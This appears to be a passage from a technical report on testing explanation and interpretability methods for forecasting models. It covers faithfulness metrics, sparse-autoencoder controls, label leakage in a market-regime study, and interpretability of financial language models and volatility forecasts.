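| Change after replacing top negative input | +6.4 | +5.5 | +5.1 | +6.2 |
| Overall score | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

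All the average changes had the expected direction, and Haag and colleagues conclude that all four methods are faithful. Testing the two directions separately is better than discarding the sign. However, the size of the changes cannot show which of the four explanations is most faithful, because the changes come from three different models and show how strongly each model depends on one input. In linear regression, replacing an input with its average changes the forecast by exactly that input's attribution, so the explanation is exact. Yet FEXVAL ranks linear regression last for faithfulness, because its change is the smallest when averaged over the two directions.

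SHAP and LIME can be compared fairly because they explain the same model, and SHAP did somewhat better in both directions. It also did better on consistency and stability, but neither shows that an explanation is correct, since a method that gave every household the same attributions would pass both tests perfectly.

The overall scores also exaggerate some differences. FEXVAL rescales each measure so that the best method in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which stretches stability scores that range only from 0.63 to 0.72 over the whole scale. Adding a fifth method could change the scores of the other four.

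### Measuring changes in the right unit

FEXVAL's formula for faithfulness divides each change by the original forecast:

faithfulness = (1/N) Σ | (f(x) − f(x̃)) / f(x) |

where x̃ is the input after the replacement and N is the number of cases. This works for household electricity because the forecasts are well above zero. Returns are often close to zero, and the formula then gives misleading results. The last column of the table assumes that the model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

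| Forecast before and after | Relative change | Change in percentage points | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% to −0.03% | 250% | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 2% to 1% | 50% | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 0% to 0.01% | Undefined | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The second change is 20 times as large as the first but scores only a fifth as much. Days when the model predicted almost zero would dominate an average over many days.

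The simplest replacement is the average change in percentage points, which is also the unit of the attributions. Dividing this average by one fixed number for the whole test allows comparisons between shares or models. The standard deviation of the forecasts is a sensible choice, because forecasts of returns usually vary much less than the returns themselves. BEExAI's range from 0 to 1 also has a fixed unit, but that unit depends on the most extreme outcomes, so one day with a fall of 20% would make every other change look small.

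For a predicted distribution, one can measure the distance between the forecasts before and after the replacement:

distance = ∫ ( F(z) − G(z) )² dz

where F and G are the two cumulative distributions. This is the CRPS formula with a second forecast in place of the outcome, so it keeps the unit of the returns. If high volatility doubles the standard deviation of a bell curve from 1.5% to 3%, the distance is 0.14 percentage points, even though the mean does not move. The distance has no sign, so a test of direction still needs a quantile or the standard deviation.

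### Checking attributions against known equations

Higgs and colleagues tested explanations on Lorenz-63, the simple chaotic system mentioned earlier, because its equations are known exactly:

dx/dt = 10(y − x)
dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

Over time, the three variables trace a two-lobed path shaped like a butterfly. The researchers trained a network to predict all three variables 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an R-squared of 0.9999. They then used the equations to calculate how a small change in each variable would affect all three after that interval.

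These derivatives are the right reference for a method that reports the network's gradient, but not for an attribution method. For LRP and similar methods, Higgs and colleagues multiplied each derivative by the current value of the variable. For integrated gradients and Shapley values, they added up the derivatives along a line from the baseline and multiplied the total by the distance from the baseline.

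The sizes of the attributions had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference, leaving out the variant of LRP that passes on only positive contributions. With the reference for the other kind of attribution method, the correlation was only 0.19 to 0.33. Agreement on signs fell less, from 0.90–1.00 to 0.65–0.76. A correct explanation can therefore appear badly wrong if the tester compares it with the reference for the other kind of method.

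The explanations were often furthest from their references where the forecasts were best. Inside the lobes, nearby paths stay close together, so a network can forecast well without learning how each variable matters. Near the crossing between the lobes, where small changes have large effects, the forecasts were worse but the explanations agreed better with the equations.

This experiment tests the network and the explanation together. A gradient is an exact property of the network, so if it differs from the derivative in the equations, the network has learned something different from the physics. The explanation may still describe the network accurately, so Higgs and colleagues treat these differences as evidence about what the network has learned.

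They also object to tests that always reward stability. Near the crossing, two almost identical states can end up in different lobes, and a good explanation should change with the forecast. The same objection applies to FEXVAL's stability score if a model has sharp thresholds.

### Controls with untrained models

Tests of internal representations need a different control. Researchers often judge an SAE by whether people or language models can describe its latents. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked whether the latents can be described only when the underlying model has been trained. They trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained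 ones.

A language model wrote a description of each latent from examples that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other examples had activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the accuracy curves for trained and random transformers overlapped. When the researchers instead gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, accuracy fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was wider in the smallest models.

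However, the latents from random transformers mostly responded to one or a few tokens, while those from trained transformers became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still passes on much of the structure of its input, so an SAE can find real but uninteresting patterns in its activations. Heap and colleagues conclude that high scores do not show that an SAE has found anything the model learned.

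The same could easily happen with a forecaster. A copy of Chronos-T5 with random weights would also react differently to high and low values, and some of its latents might get the same labels that Mishra gave to the trained model's latents. Training an SAE on such a copy would show how many labels come from the data alone.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) use trained language models but prevent part of the SAE from learning. In one version the directions of the latents stay random, in another they must stay close to their random starting values, and in a third the weights that determine when each latent is active stay random. The best of these controls scored close to ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions matched the latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing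 one fact without affecting others.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them common, and the fourth recovered 43%. This matters for forecasting, where users may most want to find rare events such as crashes.

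A model with random weights shows what an SAE finds in an untrained model, while a partly frozen SAE shows how much of a score depends on the SAE's own learning. Of these two controls, only a partly frozen SAE on the trained forecaster can be used to test effects on forecast error, because an untrained forecaster's forecasts are already useless.

### A procedure for each kind of output

The steps below apply to any output. Most of the experiments behind them concern classifiers or language models.

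1. **Measure what the attributions explain.** If they explain a contrast, measure the contrast, and if they explain a return, measure percentage points. This is an inference from how attributions work, supported by the mismatched references in the Lorenz-63 study.
2. **Compare signed changes.** Record whether each replacement moves the output in the predicted direction, and then how far. FEXVAL shows that testing both directions is practical for a forecast. Scoring direction and size separately for every input is an inference from the study of SAE latents.
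3. **Use at least two kinds of replacement.** Experiments support this directly. In the tests by Baer and colleagues, the best replacement varied with the network and the dataset. In those by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, more realistic replacements reversed the ranking of two methods.
4. **Report the classes separately.** The evidence for this is strong for time-series classifiers. For numbers, splitting the results into low, middle and high forecasts is an inference. Replacing inputs with averages tends to pull a forecast towards its usual level, so extreme forecasts have further to move whether or not the attributions are right.
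5. **Include random attributions.** They should have the same range as the real ones, as in BEExAI, which used this control for both classification and regression. For a signed test, the signs should be random too, which is an inference.
6. **Try a case with a known answer.** One can generate data from a formula and train the same kind of model on it. The artificial patterns and the Lorenz-63 study both show that this can expose problems that an average score hides, but the answer has to match the question that the method addresses.

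The table adds what is specific to each output. "Tested" means researchers have used the measure in an experiment, not that they have shown it to be the best.

| Output | What to measure | Report separately for | Control | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | Change in log-odds | Each class | Random ranking | Separate classes tested with probabilities; log-odds inferred |
| Unordered classes | Change in the contrast with a named class | Each important pair | Random ranking; attributions for a different pair | Contrast tested on images by Visser and colleagues; second control inferred |
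| Ordered classes | Change in the log-odds of passing each threshold | Each threshold | Random ranking | Inferred |
| Number | Signed change in its own unit, divided by the forecasts' standard deviation | Low, middle and high forecasts | Random scores with random signs | Both directions tested by Haag and colleagues; scaling and ranges inferred |
| Distribution | Change in the spread or a chosen quantile | Calm and turbulent periods | Random ranking | Ensemble variance tested by Bley and colleagues; the rest inferred |
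| Path | Change at each future step | Near and distant steps | Random ranking | Tested on four datasets by Li and colleagues; separate reporting inferred |
| SAE latent | Change in the output from that of the complete reconstruction, as in TSEVAL | The same groups as for the output | Model with random weights for labels; partly frozen SAE for effects | Controls tested on language models; use on forecasters inferred |
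| Probe | Accuracy, then the effect of changing the direction it found | Each class or range | Untrained model; labels that use no later data, to avoid leakage in market regimes | Untrained control tested on image classifiers by Alain and Bengio; use on forecasters inferred |

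## Financial forecasting

Share returns are harder to explain than most of the quantities discussed so far because little of their variation is predictable. An explanation can describe a forecasting model accurately and still be useless to an investor if the forecasts are no better than guesses.

### How little of a return is predictable

Researchers usually measure forecasting skill by the out-of-sample R-squared, calculated on data the model did not see during training:

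R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − b)²

where *y* is the actual return, ŷ is the forecast and *b* is a simple benchmark, such as the average past return. A forecast no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

*Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), the standard reference, compares many kinds of model using over 900 possible predictors. According to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, an ordinary linear model using all the predictors overfitted so badly that its R-squared was below zero. Penalising large coefficients or reducing the number of predictors raised it to about 0.26% for monthly returns, and decision trees and neural networks reached 0.33% to 0.40%.

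Suppose a share's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An R-squared of 0.40% lowers the mean squared error from 100 to 99.6, so the typical error falls from 10 points to 9.98. Showing that such a forecast beats the benchmark by two standard errors takes about 4,000 independent monthly returns, or more than 300 years of data for one share. Researchers pool many shares to get more data, but shares tend to rise and fall together, so each one adds less information than an independent observation would.

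Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, trained neural networks to forecast the five-day returns of large American companies. The networks did slightly worse than a constant forecast, with an R-squared of about −0.008.

If the share formula used throughout this report had an R-squared of zero, its attribution of 0.375 percentage points to yesterday's return would still be correct. The attribution would describe how the formula uses yesterday's rise, but would give no reason to expect another rise tomorrow. Faithfulness tests cannot detect this problem because they compare the explanation with the model, not with the market.

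A weak forecast can still be valuable to someone who trades many shares. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) predicted from news whether shares would rise or fall, and were right only 51.45% of the time. A portfolio based on these predictions had an annualised Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of 5.22, which is extremely high. The ratio fell to 1.99 when they weighted companies by size. Much of the profit therefore seems to have come from small companies, whose shares usually cost more to trade.

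### Changing relationships and overlapping labels

Relationships in markets also change. Suppose that for ten years a rise one day tends to be followed by another rise the next day, and after that it tends to be followed by a fall. A model trained on the first ten years will keep giving a recent rise a positive attribution after the relationship has reversed. This attribution will still be faithful to the model. Because relationships change, forecasters often retrain their models every month or year, which leaves a sequence of models to explain. Averaging attributions over the sequence can hide the reversal.

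Many of the predictors measure nearly the same thing, such as five-day and 20-day volatility, so how a method divides credit between them depends on how it handles correlated inputs. Arsenault and colleagues suggest grouping predictors into themes that a portfolio manager would recognise, such as volatility or momentum. A group's total score is often more stable than the scores of its members.

The outcomes can overlap too. If a model forecasts the return over the next five days and makes a new forecast every day, two consecutive outcomes share four of their five daily returns, so their correlation is 0.8 even if the daily returns are independent. Roy and colleagues had 206,532 examples, but these came from fifty companies over 5,534 trading days, which contain only about 1,100 non-overlapping five-day periods. A standard significance test would treat the examples as independent and greatly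 overstate the evidence. The researchers instead used a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of neighbouring days together.

Dividing returns into down, flat and up adds an arbitrary boundary, and moving it changes the attributions, as earlier examples showed. These classes can also make a model that cannot predict direction look skilful. If flat means a move of less than 0.25%, about 38% of days are flat when the daily standard deviation is 0.5%, but only 10% are when it is 2%. A model given the current volatility can therefore predict flat days better than chance, even if it cannot predict whether the share will rise or fall. Its attributions would correctly give volatility a high score, but a trader could easily mistake this for evidence that volatility predicts direction.

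### Explaining a forecast or its accuracy

Ordinary attributions show which inputs moved a forecast, but an investor may want to know which inputs made the forecasts more accurate. *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with the performance-based Shapley value (PBSV). PBSV uses the usual Shapley calculation to divide the out-of-sample error, instead of the forecast, among the inputs. The method works for any model and any measure of error, and the inputs' scores plus the error of the forecast made without any inputs add up exactly to the total error.

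The model in the table adds one contribution from volume and one from yesterday's return. All values are in percentage points, and with neither input the model forecasts zero.

| Day | Contribution of volume | Contribution of yesterday's return | Forecast | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +0.4 | −1 |
| 3 | +0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | +1 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −1 |

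Yesterday's return moves each forecast three times as much as volume does, so an ordinary ranking would put it first. But the return's contribution has the wrong sign on two of the four days, while volume's has the right sign on all four.

Forecasting zero every day gives a mean squared error of 1.00. Using volume alone lowers it to 0.64, using yesterday's return alone raises it to 1.36, and using both brings it back to 1.00. Whichever is added first, volume lowers the error by 0.36 and yesterday's return raises it by 0.36, so their PBSVs are −0.36 and +0.36. The full model is no more accurate than forecasting zero, but it would be more accurate without yesterday's return.

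On day 1 alone, yesterday's return has a PBSV of −0.72, because its large positive contribution happened to be right. On day 2 its PBSV is +1.44. Because returns are so noisy, a single day's score is mostly luck, and even an average over several years can be unreliable. As with TempShap, calculating PBSVs requires knowing the outcome.

In forecasts of American inflation, Borup and colleagues found important differences between the predictors that mattered most to the fitted models and those that improved accuracy. They used simulations to study three possible causes: overfitting, abrupt changes in how the predictors relate to the outcome, and changes in how much the predictors vary. They propose a model accordance score, which compares the ranking of predictors by their influence on the model with the ranking by their contribution to accuracy. A low score indicates that the predictors a model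 relies on most are not the ones that improve its forecasts.

The choice of error measure also matters. Multiplying every forecast by ten would greatly increase the squared error but would not change a portfolio that buys the shares with the highest forecasts. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) therefore attributes the portfolio's performance, rather than a statistical error, to the predictors. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) applies the same idea to credit scoring, where the model's output is a class.

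One can also divide the CRPS of a predicted distribution in this way. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) does so for three methods of turning a single price forecast into a distribution. In Germany, the three contributed about equally in the first part of the test period. By 2023, one of them accounted for more than 75% of the total in both Germany and Spain, a change that a single attribution for the whole period would have hidden.

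### Market regimes in a Mamba model

Investors often divide market history into regimes, such as bull, bear and sideways markets. Roy and colleagues investigated whether a neural network learns these regimes when trained to forecast returns. An earlier version of their study reported that it did, with a perfect score, but they then found that this result came from the design of the experiment.

The network was a Mamba model, which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a running summary of the past. At each step, a gate determines how much of the new input enters the summary and how much of the old summary remains. The model had six layers and received 33 input features for each of the previous 60 trading days, including returns, volatility, volume and interest rates. The data covered 2004 to 2025. The original model forecast the five-day return and also had a second output trained to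 match the current regime, which counted for much less in training than the return did.

The regime labels came from a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that assigns each day to one of a few unobserved states. The model used the S&P 500's daily return, its 20-day volatility, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, and the market's return above the risk-free rate. Roy and colleagues labeled the state with the highest average return "bull" and the state with the lowest "bear". Half of the days were bull, 38% sideways and 12% bear.

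Researchers trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the Mamba model's activations and used the latents to predict which of three regimes each day belonged to. The average F1 across the regimes was 1.00. F1 combines precision, the share of days assigned to a regime that belong to it, and recall, the share of a regime's days that the classifier finds.

Label leakage weakens this apparent evidence that the model had organised its activations around market regimes. The labels were calculated partly from the model's input variables, and the model had been trained to reproduce them as its second output.

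### Finding the source of the perfect score

Roy and colleagues removed three inputs closely related to the labels: the gap between interest rates, the market's excess return, and the VIX, an index of expected volatility. They also switched off the regime output and chose the fifty companies using only information available at the time, so that the selection did not depend on later success. With these changes, F1 fell to 0.398.

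| Classifier of the original regime labels | F1 after the controls |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on the raw inputs | 0.435 |
| SAE latents from the trained Mamba model | 0.398 |
| SAE latents from an untrained Mamba model | 0.364 |
| Linear classifier on the trained model's activations | 0.346 |

The SAE on the trained model did slightly worse than a simple classifier that used only the inputs, and not much better than an SAE on a model with random weights. Its 78% accuracy would look respectable on its own, but a classifier can have high accuracy by getting the most common regime right, while F1 gives each regime equal weight.

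The researchers tested the regime output and the three inputs separately to find out which part of the original design had produced the perfect score.

| | Label-related inputs included | Label-related inputs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Regime output trained | 1.00 | About 0.37 to 0.40 |
| Regime output switched off | About 0.37 to 0.40 | 0.398 |

Only the combination produced the perfect score. A likely explanation is that the model needed the inputs to calculate the label accurately, and only training with the second output rewarded it for doing so.

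The controls left some overlap between the inputs and the labels, because the 20-day volatility of the S&P 500 was still an input and had also helped define the labels. Labels made from variables that the model never receives are therefore a cleaner test. On one such set, the SAE latents scored 0.343, random features scored 0.315, and logistic regression on the raw inputs scored 0.341, so there was little sign that any method could identify these regimes.

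The original result had passed several standard checks. The score stayed near 1.00 in later years and in crises such as 2008 and the pandemic, and it fell when the researchers shuffled the labels. But the same inputs define the label in every period, so leakage would produce these results too. Testing on later data protects against overfitting to one period but doesn't detect a label that can be calculated from the inputs. Regime labels can also leak future information, because a hidden Markov model fitted to the whole history uses later returns to label earlier days.

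### What survived the controls

Roy and colleagues also withdrew their other main findings, that gates in different layers specialised in crises, noise and trends. With the controls in place, the average gate value differed by only about 1% between bull and bear markets, and no layer stood out.

They had also reported that removing "bear" latents affected activations 14 times as much in bear markets as in other regimes. But they had selected those latents because they were more active in bear markets, so the result was partly circular. When they instead selected the latents that varied most, removing them had almost the same effect in all three regimes. A method for detecting regime changes from the latents was right in 2.2% of its alarms, compared with 2.1% for randomly shifted dates.

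The model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.00184, about the same as that of a constant forecast. Removing the active latents in the final layer raised the error by 0.122, making the forecasts far worse than a constant one, while removing the same number of random latents raised it by only 0.00002. Because the model had no forecasting skill to lose, the researchers conclude only that the active latents are connected to the output, not that the model needed them to forecast.

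One latent had a correlation of 0.79 with an index of financial stress that was not among the inputs, and another had a correlation of 0.72 with official recession dates. The latents had much weaker correlations with two other outside measures, of the risk of extreme losses and the volatility of volatility. Roy and colleagues suspect that the latents that correlated with stress and recessions mostly follow the volatility in the inputs, which tends to rise during periods of stress. The correlation with recessions is also based on only two recessions, in 2007–2009 and 2020.

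This one study does not show that forecasting models never learn market regimes. A model with no skill at forecasting returns may have learned little about the market at all, so it is a poor test of whether forecasting models learn regimes.

### Language models that read financial news

Language models make it easier to find recognisable concepts, because financial news already contains words for them. Chen and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open language model from Google, with an existing SAE of 131,072 latents. They generated sample texts on 46 topics, such as inflation and hedging, and selected the 7,278 latents that responded most strongly and specifically to a single topic.

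They then showed the model articles from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked how each would affect one of 14 economic variables. The model answered P for an increase, N for a decrease or U for uncertain. The quantity they explained was

log( p(P) / p(N) )

which is the contrast between two of the three answers. For each latent, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of this quantity and added up the results over all the words in the article. A latent that made "uncertain" more likely by lowering the other two probabilities in the same proportion would score zero.

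The explanations looked sensible for both business investment and the interest rate on highly rated corporate bonds. Corporate finance topics accounted for 61% of the total size of the contributions for business investment. For the bond rate, the largest group of topics was financial markets, and fixed income made up 60% of that group. But across the whole period, the model's forecasts of the bond rate had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of professional forecasters. The attributions show that the model linked bond rates to relevant news, but they don't show that it had learned whether that news would raise or lower them.

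Chen and colleagues also asked the model which topics had influenced its answers. Its reports had a statistically significant correlation with the attributions for ten of the 14 variables, but not for the other four, which included both interest rates. The attributions are only gradient-based approximations, but the disagreement is still a good reason not to rely on the model's own reports.

Changing latents provides more direct evidence. During the 2008 crisis, the model predicted that the interest rate on three-month government debt would rise, while professional forecasters expected a fall. Increasing a latent linked to quantitative easing, the purchase of bonds by a central bank, reversed the prediction. The researchers chose this latent after seeing the mistake, so the experiment shows that the latent can influence the forecast but doesn't show that changing it would improve forecasts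 in a future crisis.

In another experiment, the model classified more than two million news alerts as good or bad for a company's stock. Reducing a latent for positive sentiment gradually lowered the share of alerts classified as good from 67.6% to 58.4%. The Sharpe ratio of a portfolio based on these classifications rose from 4.24 to 4.51. Prompting the model to be less optimistic lowered the share of alerts classified as good to almost zero and made the portfolio perform much worse.

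A separate logistic regression on the latents made the predictions that were right 51.45% of the time. The same regression on the language model's ordinary final-layer activations was right 50.90% of the time. The coefficients of the regression on the latents show which latents raise the predicted probability of a gain, but they explain that regression and not a forecast by the language model. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the SAE and how much from choosing latents related to finance.

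In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025) studied simpler choices between words. They gave GPT-2 the prompt "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely" and compared the logits of "rise" and "fall" at each layer. The early layers favoured "fall", and the later ones increasingly favoured "rise". The difference between the logits is a good measure of the choice between the two words, but it doesn't measure the size of a price change.

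They also used patching to find attention heads that supported answers such as "increase" after a statement about growing revenue. In their example, the corrupted prompt changes only the answer at the end, from "increase" to "decrease", and still says that revenue is growing. To test whether the model uses the news about revenue, they would need a corrupted prompt that says revenue is falling.

Another experiment used SAE latents from the language model Gemma-2B to train a decision tree to predict from headlines whether a share would rise or fall. The important latents included those for financial terms, stock ticker symbols and place names. Ticker symbols may have helped because certain companies' shares rose during the period studied, in which case the tree would have learned little about interpreting news.

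Tatsat and Shater also asked Gemma-2B to rate financial statements on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Increasing a latent for credit risk raised the number of correct "very positive" answers from 654 to 953. Many of the original wrong answers were "somewhat positive", one step away, so the latent may simply have made the model's answers more extreme. Increasing an unrelated latent by the same amount would help show whether the improvement was specific to the credit risk latent.

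Neither study explains a numerical prediction by a language model. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they average the answers for many articles into one number, but they explain only how the model processes each article. Explaining a forecast of +0.4% would require measuring how a latent changes the number or its predicted distribution.

### Forecasting volatility

Volatility is much easier to predict than returns because calm and turbulent periods tend to last, so it is a better subject for such experiments. *Interpretability of Financial Machine Learning Models* (de la Borbolla Monge, O'Connor and colleagues) compares several ways of forecasting the next month's volatility of the S&P 500 from 11 market and economic variables.

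The most transparent model was linear regression. Relevance-based prediction takes a weighted average of past outcomes, giving more weight to months that resemble the current one or were unusual, so the user can see which past months influenced a forecast. Its single-cell version uses all the variables at once, while the version with several cells combines forecasts from different sets of variables. The researchers compared these methods with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that processes data from the past 18 months in order. They trained a second GRU on artificial data from a linear regression before training it on the real data.

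| Model | R-squared for 2014–2025, trained once | R-squared for 1996–2025, updated every year |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.091 | 0.325 |
| Relevance-based, one cell | −0.068 | 0.189 |
| Relevance-based, several cells | 0.213 | 0.388 |
| GRU | −0.050 | −54.4 |
| GRU first trained on artificial data | −0.123 | −1.35 |

The best R-squared is roughly 100 times the best monthly R-squared for returns. Transparent methods took first and second place, ahead of the neural networks, so choosing an interpretable method did not reduce accuracy here. But this was hardly a fair test of neural networks in general, because the GRU had about 26,000 parameters and only about 300 months of training data. In simulations with 600 months of data, the GRUs still did worse than linear regression, although the gap narrowed when the true relationships were more complicated.

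The researchers explained the GRUs by slightly changing one past value at a time and measuring the effect on the forecast. For the GRU first trained on artificial data, the most recent volatility mattered most, and older values mattered steadily less. The pattern was almost the same in the training and test data, which they consider a sign that the model generalises well. Yet this GRU had a negative R-squared in both comparisons, so its forecasts were worse than always predicting the average volatility of the test period.

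The pretrained GRU's sensitivities may have looked so reasonable because of its artificial training data. A linear regression on recent volatility generated that data, so the GRU had learned to respond to recent volatility before it saw any real data. The ordinary GRU's sensitivities were large and swung between positive and negative from month to month, which the researchers took as a sign of a very poor fit. Implausible sensitivities can therefore reveal a bad model, but plausible ones do not guarantee a good forecast, as the pretrained GRU shows.
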